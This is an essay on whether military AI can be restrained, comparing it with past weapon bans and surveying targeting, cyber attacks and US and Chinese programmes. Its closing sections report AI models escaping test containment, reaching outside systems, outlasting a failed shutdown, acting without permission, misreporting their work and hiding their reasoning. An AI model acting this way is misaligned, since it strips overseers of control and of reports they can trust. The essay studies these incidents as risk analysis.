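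Space weapons became harder to limit as peaceful and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit, when satellites did few things and American intelligence could tell a scientific one from a bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time, although both saw the danger of an arms race. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

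The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement among Vaynman and Volpe's five hardest cases, and they consider it flawed. They don't explain why governments agreed to it without inspections, but low military value is a good candidate. If that is the reason, the treaty is a poor guide to the other technologies in the group. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into that group, and governments consider AI important.

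### Can a taboo replace low value?

The political scientist Richard Price offers the main alternative to explanations from military value. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) asks why people regard gas as uniquely shameful when many other weapons kill just as cruelly. Other writers had called the aversion irrational because realists expect bans to work only on useless weapons. Price traces it to history, including an old prohibition on poison that delegates at The Hague accepted almost without discussion. The delegates also banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had developed them.

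The taboo did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. But governments signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925, and in the Second World War the main European armies held large stocks of gas and did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was an important reason, and Price gives others, including that armies were not ready to use gas. Later generations treated this restraint as evidence that gas was morally unacceptable. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, someone argued that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it, although nobody present knew why Germany had held back.

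In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons, since both sides in the Syrian civil war denied responsibility and Syria then joined the treaty banning them. The denials suggest that users of gas expect condemnation. But Syrian government forces went on using chemical weapons for years, so the taboo discouraged the use of gas without preventing it. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the Syrian government had no reason to fear chemical retaliation. Taboos seem to work best when a rival could retaliate, so it is hard to say how much shame achieves by itself.

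### Five weapons compared

The table sets each weapon's judged value beside what governments then did.

| Weapon | Judged value at the time | Agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Some, but falling as the Cold War ended | Total ban with inspections, 1993 | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria cheated |
| Blinding lasers | Low, because armies could use other lasers | Ban on lasers designed to blind permanently, 1995 | Has held well |
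| Landmines | Useful, and highest for countries expecting an invasion | Ban on mines aimed at people, 1997 | Five states bordering Russia gave notice to leave in 2025 |
| Missile defence | Doubtful against a large attack | Strict limits, 1972 | The United States left in 2002 |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Limits on numbers, testing and spread | Fewer weapons and tests, but no abolition |

Chemical weapons come closest to disproving the claim that governments give up only weapons they do not value. The United States kept its chemical weapons when it renounced biological ones in 1969, and it began making a new type of chemical shell in 1987. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy the whole stockpile and to give up retaliating with chemical weapons once a treaty was in force.

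Chemical weapons had not become less effective in those four years, but the war for which the Americans kept them had become much less likely. Soviet forces were leaving central Europe, and Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Political upheaval may also have helped. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that changes of leadership and social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. The chemical ban is therefore evidence that governments will give up a weapon they valued a few years earlier, but weaker evidence that they will give up one they still badly want. The ban also needed inspectors, which the germ treaty did not have.

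Blinding lasers fit the low-value argument better. Governments adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, and 110 states had ratified it by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, though engineers seem to have designed them mainly to disable enemy sensors. The treaty does not ban those weapons or lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, so an army loses little by giving up lasers that blind permanently. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban's narrowness helps explain its success.

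The landmine treaty was more ambitious, because armies around the world already had mines and thought them useful. Watts credits the treaty to a long campaign that made mines notorious. But the countries with the largest investments, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out, and many of those that joined did not expect an invasion. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving. All five border Russia, and they said that the danger from it had made mines necessary again. Norway also borders Russia but decided that the ban was worth keeping.

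The agreement on missile defence ended in much the same way. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. American officials doubted that a defence could stop a large attack, and they expected the other side to answer it by building more missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes several aims the Nixon administration pursued in the treaty, including stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union. By 2001 President George W. Bush was more worried about a country such as North Korea launching a few missiles, which a modest defence might stop. The United States gave six months' notice, as the treaty allowed, and left in June 2002.

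Nuclear weapons show what governments can agree on when they value a weapon highly. Watts calls them "remarkably regulation resistant", since even the prospect of human annihilation has not persuaded their owners to accept a specific ban. But the world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea tested one. Most countries have also promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants. These gains are fragile. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the exchange of information under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*), and the treaty expired in February 2026.

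Governments have even abolished some nuclear missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700. These were modern weapons that both armies wanted. But each side kept other missiles and aircraft that could strike many of the same targets. As with blinding lasers, a useful weapon is easier to give up when something else can serve most of the same purposes. The treaty also allowed inspectors into sensitive sites. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

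South Africa went further and dismantled its six nuclear bombs at the end of the Cold War. It is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By then the war in neighbouring Angola was ending, Soviet influence in the region was fading, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Its officials had come to see the bombs as a burden, so even this case is not an example of a government giving up a weapon it still thought essential.

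### Do people call a weapon useless because it is banned?

All these comparisons may be circular, because historians often judge a weapon's value after the ban, and the ban may have shaped their judgment. If they call every banned weapon useless and every surviving weapon useful, the theory will fit every case without explaining why any weapon was banned.

Watts writes that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough advantage to count as effective, and lists them among the weapons that governments readily gave up. Scharre and Lamberth think these weapons did offer an advantage, which armies chose to forgo. Both theories can account for the ban, because each relies on a judgment of the weapons' military value that fits it.

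A ban can also make a weapon less useful. An army that may not use gas has little reason to train with it, buy it or plan around it. Price cites a German account suggesting that international law was part of the reason Germany gave low priority to chemical weapons before and during the Second World War. Someone who looked only at the German stockpile might conclude that Germany refrained from using gas because it was useless, even if the law had helped to make it so.

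To avoid circular reasoning, we need judgments of military value that officials made before a weapon was given up or kept, preferably in private. This evidence is much better for some cases than for others.

- Germ weapons pass. American officials called them nearly useless in secret papers in October 1969, before Nixon renounced them and before any treaty banned possession, though the old taboo against using them may have influenced those officials.
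- Nuclear weapons pass. Their owners have rated them highly since 1945, and the prediction that they would refuse abolition has held for eight decades.
- The landmine withdrawals pass, and they are the strongest case. The treaty had discouraged its members from planning to use mines, so any effect of the ban should have made mines look less useful. Five governments still raised their estimate, and then they left.
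- Missile defence passes for 2002, since American politicians had argued for years that the country needed it before Bush ended the treaty. The evidence for 1972 is weaker, because the Nixon administration was building a defence while negotiating limits on it, and may have valued it partly as something to trade.
- Blinding lasers pass only in part. The Pentagon gave up the idea shortly before the 1995 conference, but it did so under pressure from campaigners, and no army had tried the weapon in battle.
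- Chemical weapons mostly fail. Seventy years of legal and moral pressure had already affected what armies thought of gas by 1993, and nobody can separate that from its value on the battlefield.

The cases that pass support a modest version of the theory. Weapons that governments judged to be of high military value have reliably escaped abolition, and governments have twice left a treaty because they came to value a weapon more. It is less clear that low value leads to a ban, because only biological weapons provide a clean test, and banning them also took political pressure.

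The Hague bans of 1899 are a warning that low estimates of a weapon's military value may not last. Delegates banned gas shells that did not yet exist and bombs dropped from balloons that could barely steer, so they judged the weapons without hindsight. Both bans were easy to accept because neither weapon seemed essential. Within twenty years armies had used gas on a huge scale, beginning with cylinders that the ban on shells did not cover, and aircraft had bombed London and Paris.

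## How much military advantage does AI offer?

AI is already more useful to armed forces than germ weapons ever were to the United States. Soldiers use it to find targets, hackers use it to break into computer networks, and the American and Chinese governments are planning their future forces around it. The size of the eventual advantage is much less certain, because many of the biggest claims are predictions. The evidence also differs between narrow battlefield systems, which do one job such as recognising vehicles in video, and frontier AI, where one model can write code, summarise intelligence and draft a plan.

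### Targeting, drones and planning

Narrow AI systems have a longer record in war than general-purpose ones. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes its Maven Smart System as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted some drones with software that steers them on the final approach to a target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

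The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is the clearest example of AI use in a large military campaign. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of elements of the campaign, including their own units, and to assign targets for thousands of strikes. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 360 a day. Iran also used AI to help track targets, from oil tankers to American helicopters.

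The number of strikes is weak evidence by itself of AI's military advantage, since the coalition that attacked Iraq in 1991 flew tens of thousands of strike sorties in six weeks without anything like today's AI. The Iran war better illustrates the kind of work AI does. After the opening weeks, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before circling American drones could find and destroy them. Each side then had to work out whether it had hit its target or needed to try again. One military analysis called this a "90-second war", repeated over several months.

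Public evidence that frontier AI helps in battle is weaker than the evidence that it helps in cyber operations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to carry out an attack. It also lists partnerships between contractors and leading AI companies, which Fujimoto and Benz expect to bring frontier models into such tools. The partnerships show demand for the models, but not that a general-purpose model has made an army fight better.

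### Cyber operations

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks by AI agents. The agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These are programs that let AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Security firms first built them to test their clients' defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

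The NCSC says these tools work faster than human attackers who lack them, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failure. They are also cheap to run at scale. They can now find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The same findings limit what anyone can claim for AI. The tools exploited no new kind of weakness and gave the typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. They are also noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

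An army could still gain a lot from such tools, because many organisations have poor security. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a speech by Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, which expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across essential national infrastructure. A state that could shut down an enemy's power or transport this way would not need any new technique.

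The attacks that the NCSC describes also come mostly from people running cheap open models or buying illegal access to commercial ones, so they are weak evidence of what an intelligence service could do with a frontier model. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Those states also have the most reason to keep their use of it secret, so public reports probably understate the military value of AI in this field. The title of the agency's December 2026 warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is less cautious than its November findings.

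AI also helps defenders. Horne says it lets engineers find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, still expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable.

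### What the United States and China are planning

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the American armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy he issued for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, has seven leading projects. One would build AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Another would give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading commercial models. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

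He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what its operators intend. No one in the 1969 review made a similar argument for germ weapons, and even the Joint Chiefs defended them mainly as inexpensive insurance.

The budget request for 2027 matches the ambition. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gives these figures:

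| Purpose | Amount requested for 2027 |
|---|---|
| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion, including $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal" |
| Drones and other autonomous systems | $53.6 billion |
| Defence against drones | $20.6 billion, of which $14.4 billion also counts towards the drone total |
| Cyber security | $20.5 billion |

Most of the drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and develops autonomous systems. The group had $225.9 million in 2026 and would get $54.6 billion in 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). This is apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The sum would rank among the world's ten largest military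 budgets, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026). By comparison, the entire American biological warfare programme of 1969 cost a little over $300 million a year in today's money.

Congress may not grant the full request, however. All but $1 billion of the group's money depends on a separate $350 billion bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the bill was "not going to happen".

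The Senate Appropriations Committee's plan, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, moves nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular budget and lists drones among its priorities. But missiles and missile defence appear to take up about $50 billion of that, which would leave less than $20 billion for drones and everything else. Congress may therefore provide much less than Hegseth wants, though still far more than the group received in 2026.

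The Pentagon's reaction to that risk is better evidence of how much it values drones than the size of the request. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if the bill failed, officials would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect the money for drones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Hegseth has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to a budget guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A permanent command would create a group of officers whose careers depend on drones.

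China's government publishes no figure for military AI spending, so the evidence comes from its doctrine and purchasing. For a decade the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has pursued what it calls "intelligentization". AI Frontiers describes three aims: AI that helps commanders disrupt the steps by which an enemy finds and attacks targets, drone swarms that overwhelm defences, and operations that influence how people think. A new branch, the Information Support Force, is building a network to combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online.

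The Chinese plans also differ from the American ones. Hegseth wants small teams to compete and experiment, while China's leaders hope that AI will let them direct operations from Beijing. Both governments plan to use AI in ways that suit how they already prefer to run their armed forces, which makes it harder to imagine either giving it up.

### The planners' objections, applied to AI

The table shows how the 1969 objections to germ weapons apply to both kinds of AI. It also includes civilian profit, which germ weapons lacked and which affects how many people would resist a ban.

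| Feature | Germ weapons in 1969 | Battlefield AI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Officials had little data on how many people an attack would disable. | Software trained on data from one war can misjudge the next. | Language models have escalated suddenly in simulated crises. |
| Confinable effects | Kissinger worried that an epidemic could cross from Western to Eastern Europe. | A drone strike harms people near the target but does not spread. | Criminals and state-sponsored groups now use the same AI hacking tool. |
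| Speed | Victims would fall ill about two weeks after an attack. | American drones in the Iran war hunted launchers in a cycle that one analysis put at 90 seconds. | AI agents can find in minutes a weakness that people had missed for years. |
| Redundancy beside nuclear arms | Missiles and bombers would already have destroyed the cities that germs might infect. | A nuclear weapon cannot destroy one hidden launcher and spare the town around it. | A nuclear weapon cannot steal an enemy's plans. |
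| Support in the armed forces | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs stopped defending the weapons within one meeting. | The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group. | Hegseth ordered the newest models into use within 30 days of release. |
| Civilian profit | The government paid for the whole programme and had nothing to sell. | The Army is buying drones that derive from commercial ones. | Private investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into American AI. |

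AI does worst on predictability. Tests can show how often a drone recognises a tank, but the result holds only in similar conditions, and an enemy will change the conditions on purpose. AI Frontiers reports that both sides in recent Chinese war games practised ways to "break intelligence", each using AI to try to distort what the other perceived.

Commanders can tolerate unreliability better in AI drones than in germ weapons, because a small, cheap weapon allows another attempt. If each drone hits its target 40% of the time and three attack independently, the probability of at least one hit is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A germ attack on a city did not allow this kind of retry, since nobody would know for two weeks whether the first attack had worked. But the calculation fails if a single cause, such as new jamming or camouflage, defeats every drone.

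How well AI's effects can be contained depends on what it controls. A drone's warhead has a known blast radius, but malicious software can spread beyond its target, as it did in 2017, when Russian malware aimed at Ukraine disrupted companies around the world. AI that writes or steers such software carries the same risk. A frontier system that acted against its operators' orders would be even harder to contain, and this may be the AI risk most like an epidemic.

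AI differs most from biological weapons in speed, and the value of speed often depends on crossing a threshold. If an Iranian crew needs ten minutes to bring out a launcher, fire and hide again, a search that takes fifteen minutes achieves nothing, but one that takes five can leave time to destroy the launcher before the crew hides it. A modest improvement in software can therefore turn a useless capability into a decisive one. Biological weapons offered no similar gain, because better aircraft or staff work would not have made the disease act faster.

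Support for AI in the armed forces is strong at the top but harder to judge lower down. Hegseth set up a monthly board to remove barriers to AI and ordered a funding review of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of it, which suggests that not every officer is keen. Some of the enthusiasm may reflect what the secretary wants, just as several agencies in 1969 were following Laird. Unlike Laird, who opposed the weapon under review, Hegseth is pushing for AI, and a future secretary who opposed it would have to argue against the companies and commanders who now depend on it.

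AI's civilian profits lower its cost to the armed forces and give more people a stake in whether it is restricted. Hegseth's strategy relies on private investment to supply computing power and models. Much of this technology suits military work without alteration. According to AI Frontiers, more than 90% of military jobs are support roles, such as medicine and logistics, and most of these have civilian equivalents. Few people outside the biological weapons programme lost anything when Nixon closed it, but a comparable limit on AI would affect companies, their investors and their customers.

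Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison compared AI with nuclear weapons in a 2023 essay, and Fujimoto and Benz summarise three differences they saw. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, but AI is digital. AI also advances so fast that it may have changed before negotiators finish a treaty. AI differs from germ weapons in the same three ways, though germ weapons never needed plants as large as nuclear weapons do. Kissinger and Allison still wanted the United States to begin talks with China.

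### Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

AI does many jobs that nuclear weapons cannot, and some analysts fear it could also make nuclear weapons a less reliable deterrent.

Nuclear deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Countries hide some of theirs on submarines and on trucks that move around on land. Finding them means combining satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and underwater sound, and there is far more of this data than analysts can read. AI is good at this kind of analysis. A government that could find all of an enemy's hidden missiles could destroy them first, and the enemy's threat to retaliate would no longer deter an attack.

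The attacker has to be almost perfect, though. Suppose an enemy has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers that survive on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A leader who trusted a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would still expect to lose cities to retaliation. The defender looks less safe if the attacker can also shoot down a few of the surviving missiles. The United States has asked for $17.9 billion in 2027 for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. The chances of destroying each launcher may also depend on each other, since a single breakthrough in detection could expose many launchers at once.

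There are good reasons to doubt that such a breakthrough is near. Software can only analyse what a sensor has recorded, and seawater blocks most radio waves and light, so a deep submarine may leave little to analyse. The side hiding its weapons can also use decoys, dig tunnels, move the weapons more often or build more missiles, and it can use AI to plan all of this.

The Iran war supports the sceptics on this point. Iranian crews kept firing missiles and drones from hiding for months while American drones circled overhead. Russia and China have much stronger air defences, so it would be harder to keep aircraft above their launchers. But Iran did lose launchers, and the war shows that searching with AI can be fast, though far from complete.

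A government also could not test a disarming strike before relying on it. A commentary in AI Frontiers points out that nobody has data on how to fight a nuclear war, so nobody can train a system for one. It also argues that leaders will never let AI decide on a nuclear launch. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep that decision, and a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none that concerned nuclear decisions. AI and nuclear command are less separate in the United States, which, according to Fujimoto and Benz, has a plan to connect nuclear command with the network that uses AI to sort information for commanders.

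Fear of an AI capability may influence governments before the capability exists. China has about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, according to AI Frontiers, so it has more reason to worry about losing a few. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can build more of them or prepare to launch at the first warning. New gliding missiles that manoeuvre around radar, partly with the help of AI, could add to the pressure by cutting the time to decide on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

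If AI made hidden missiles easy to find, it would be among the most valuable military technologies ever built. It would also be among the most dangerous, so both sides would have a reason to limit that use. Present evidence supports only the smaller claim that AI is useful even to countries with nuclear weapons, because it helps in the wars they actually fight, even if it never puts submarines at risk.

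### The sceptics' case

Armed forces have been slow to turn AI into working equipment. The Pentagon's earlier drone programme, Replicator, was supposed to buy thousands of cheap drones quickly but struggled to meet its targets, and the Wall Street Journal reported a string of test failures in September 2025, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Officials then moved the programme to Special Operations Command, where it became the autonomous warfare group that now wants $54.6 billion.

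In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticised the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology and said the armed forces had been slow to apply the lessons of recent wars to their training. Nearly a year after Congress passed a large one-time increase in defence spending in 2025, officials had committed only half the money. Spending another $54 billion well in a single year would be difficult.

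AI can also fail in ways that matter more in war than in an office. AI Frontiers notes that language models still invent facts and that most were trained on the open internet, a poor source when lives depend on accuracy. Military data does not solve the problem, because wars differ. Records of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan are of little use in a naval war with China. An enemy will also feed false information to any system it knows about. AI can still be useful, since commanders can check a suggested target before they strike it, but checking gives up some of the speed that made AI attractive.

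Rivals can copy much of what works. Iran, a much weaker power than the United States, also used AI for targeting in the same war. Hackers run their tools on open models that anyone can download. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" because they had not expected a Chinese model to be so good. The Pentagon acknowledged that other armies have drones too when it requested $20.6 billion to defend against them.

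When rivals copy a military technology, the leader's advantage shrinks, but the technology can still be worth having. If both sides have drones that find targets quickly, neither may gain much over the other, but a side that gave them up alone would be at a serious disadvantage. A president who renounced military AI without waiting for other countries, as Nixon did with germ weapons, would have to accept being slower than every enemy that kept it. Both sides might be no worse off if they gave up the same capability together and each could check that the other had done so.

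The strongest doubts are about whether AI's military value has been demonstrated or is only expected. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. In early November, British officials said that software companies were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks using AI. The prediction may be coming true, but governments were acting on it before they had much evidence for it.

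Before the First World War, many generals thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. AI Frontiers argues that these technologies turned out to favour the defence, and that the generals' belief hastened war in 1914. Many strategists now believe that AI gives the advantage to whoever strikes first, and they may be wrong in the same way.

AI makes such mistakes more likely because its power is hard to measure. Intelligence officers can count ships and warheads. Counting data centres shows them how much computing power a rival has, but little about how its models would perform in battle. In the 1950s, American officials overestimated Soviet numbers and wrongly concluded that the United States was behind in bombers and then in missiles, and fear of these gaps shaped policy.

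Governments base their decisions on how much value they expect, and their expectations for AI are extremely high. President Trump's National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future", and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in it. According to AI Frontiers, leaders see the race as one that only one side can win. Before 1914, Germany remained a serious naval rival to Britain with 59% as many new battleships, and China has deterred the United States with 16% as many warheads. But few leaders would feel safe with 59% of a rival's AI capability, let alone 16%, because they fear they could never catch up.

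The low opinion of germ weapons in 1969 was based on 25 years of work and large field trials. Confidence in military AI has formed much faster and could still fall if the systems perform poorly in battle. Early setbacks have not reduced it. Seven months after reports of failed drone tests, the Pentagon asked Congress for about 240 times as much money for the office that had taken over the programme.

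## Could the danger of losing control make AI a poor weapon?

Some people who want governments to restrain AI argue that it would make a poor weapon, because a sufficiently advanced system would escape its owners' control and so be of little use, or even harmful, to any state that built it. Nixon made a similar case in public in 1969, when he said that germ warfare had "potentially uncontrollable consequences". The argument has become stronger in 2026, because AI companies have had trouble keeping their most capable models within limits. But the same models have also become more useful, and governments that want them for war may notice that before they notice the risk.

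### The argument from uncontrollability

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called the competition to build superhuman AI a suicide race, because the winner would lose control along with everyone else. Katja Grace, who studies the likely effects of AI, argued in a 2022 essay that people are too quick to call the competition an arms race. The winner of an arms race gets something, but if the first superhuman system would kill everyone, there is nothing to win, and a rival's effort gives a country no reason to try harder.

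Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, argues that such systems would take power from their owners instead of giving it to them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites him for the view that nobody should ever develop AI beyond certain levels.

Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A weapon is useful to a state only if it does what the state's commanders intend.
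2. Nobody knows how to make a system that is much more capable than people follow orders reliably.
3. Competing states will keep making their systems more capable.
4. At some level of capability, a system will act against its operators' intentions, and they will be unable to stop it.
5. The harm will fall on the state that built the system as well as on its enemies.
6. Beyond that level, AI therefore has little or negative military value, even for the state that gets there first.

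The conclusion applies only to systems beyond the level in step 4, so it gives an army no reason to give up a drone that recognises tanks or software that sorts satellite pictures. Governments also act on their own judgement of AI's value, which may differ from its real value, so even if every step is true, the argument can restrain a government only if its officials believe it before they build the system.

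Germs are an imperfect parallel. Nixon's warning of an epidemic overstated the danger from the American arsenal, and his planners had other reasons to reject the weapons. Nobody knows whether fear of an epidemic would have been enough by itself. With AI, the fear of losing control would have to outweigh large military benefits without those other reasons. But AI could also turn out to be harder to control than germs, which only drift with the wind, because a capable system might find a way around the barriers its operators set up.

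### What AI companies found in 2026

OpenAI had the most public trouble. In July, its models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, as it explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

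On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models. It also put its largest planned run on hold. It had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, would reach the "critical" level on its scale of hacking ability, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After more safety tests, OpenAI released Astra in early September but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

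In the next incident, on 20 September, an unreleased research model reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The model was learning to answer questions with a stored copy of the web and was supposed to have no access to the live internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timing. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

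OpenAI had written a safety case for this work, a structured argument from evidence that the work is safe enough. It admitted that the safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI already penalised such escapes in training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Daily), but the penalty had not prevented this one. The company stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the training run involved.

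On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without human help. But it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without permission or use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

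Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests and found three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. Two of the companies whose systems were reached noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during a test, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In both Anthropic's and Meta's cases, the models got out because people had set up the test environment wrongly.

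None of these incidents was a full loss of control, because people could still stop the systems. They are better evidence that models act outside their instructions and that the means of stopping them can fail for hours. The harm was small, and no armed force was involved.

People who work on the strongest models are more worried than the incidents alone would suggest. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their best internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think researchers can fix this, and others want to stop training new models. Anonymous accounts are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves, but these people have seen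 systems that outsiders have not.

### Would a government see the danger in time?

GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the main problem with assuming AI would make a poor weapon. The model was more capable than its predecessor but harder to trust. If that pattern continues, AI's military value could rise with each generation until one escapes control, and officials would have seen only successes before then. OpenAI could shelve the model and keep selling an older one, but a government losing a war might use such a model anyway.

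A record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a system had a 3% chance of an accident on each run, an army would still have about a 5% chance of running it 100 times without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 100 clean runs can rule out, with about 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3%, and only for that system under those conditions. They provide little evidence about a more capable successor.

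Tests can miss problems too. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), some staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Mills's sources say that some of the most advanced internal models also hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". In that case, a government would see fewer warning signs when it most needed them.

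The events of 2026 are also evidence against the gloomiest version of this objection. People noticed small failures well before any large one, and OpenAI stopped work twice within three months. But both pauses were short, and the company resumed with stronger barriers. It expects its future models to be more capable than the one it shelved.

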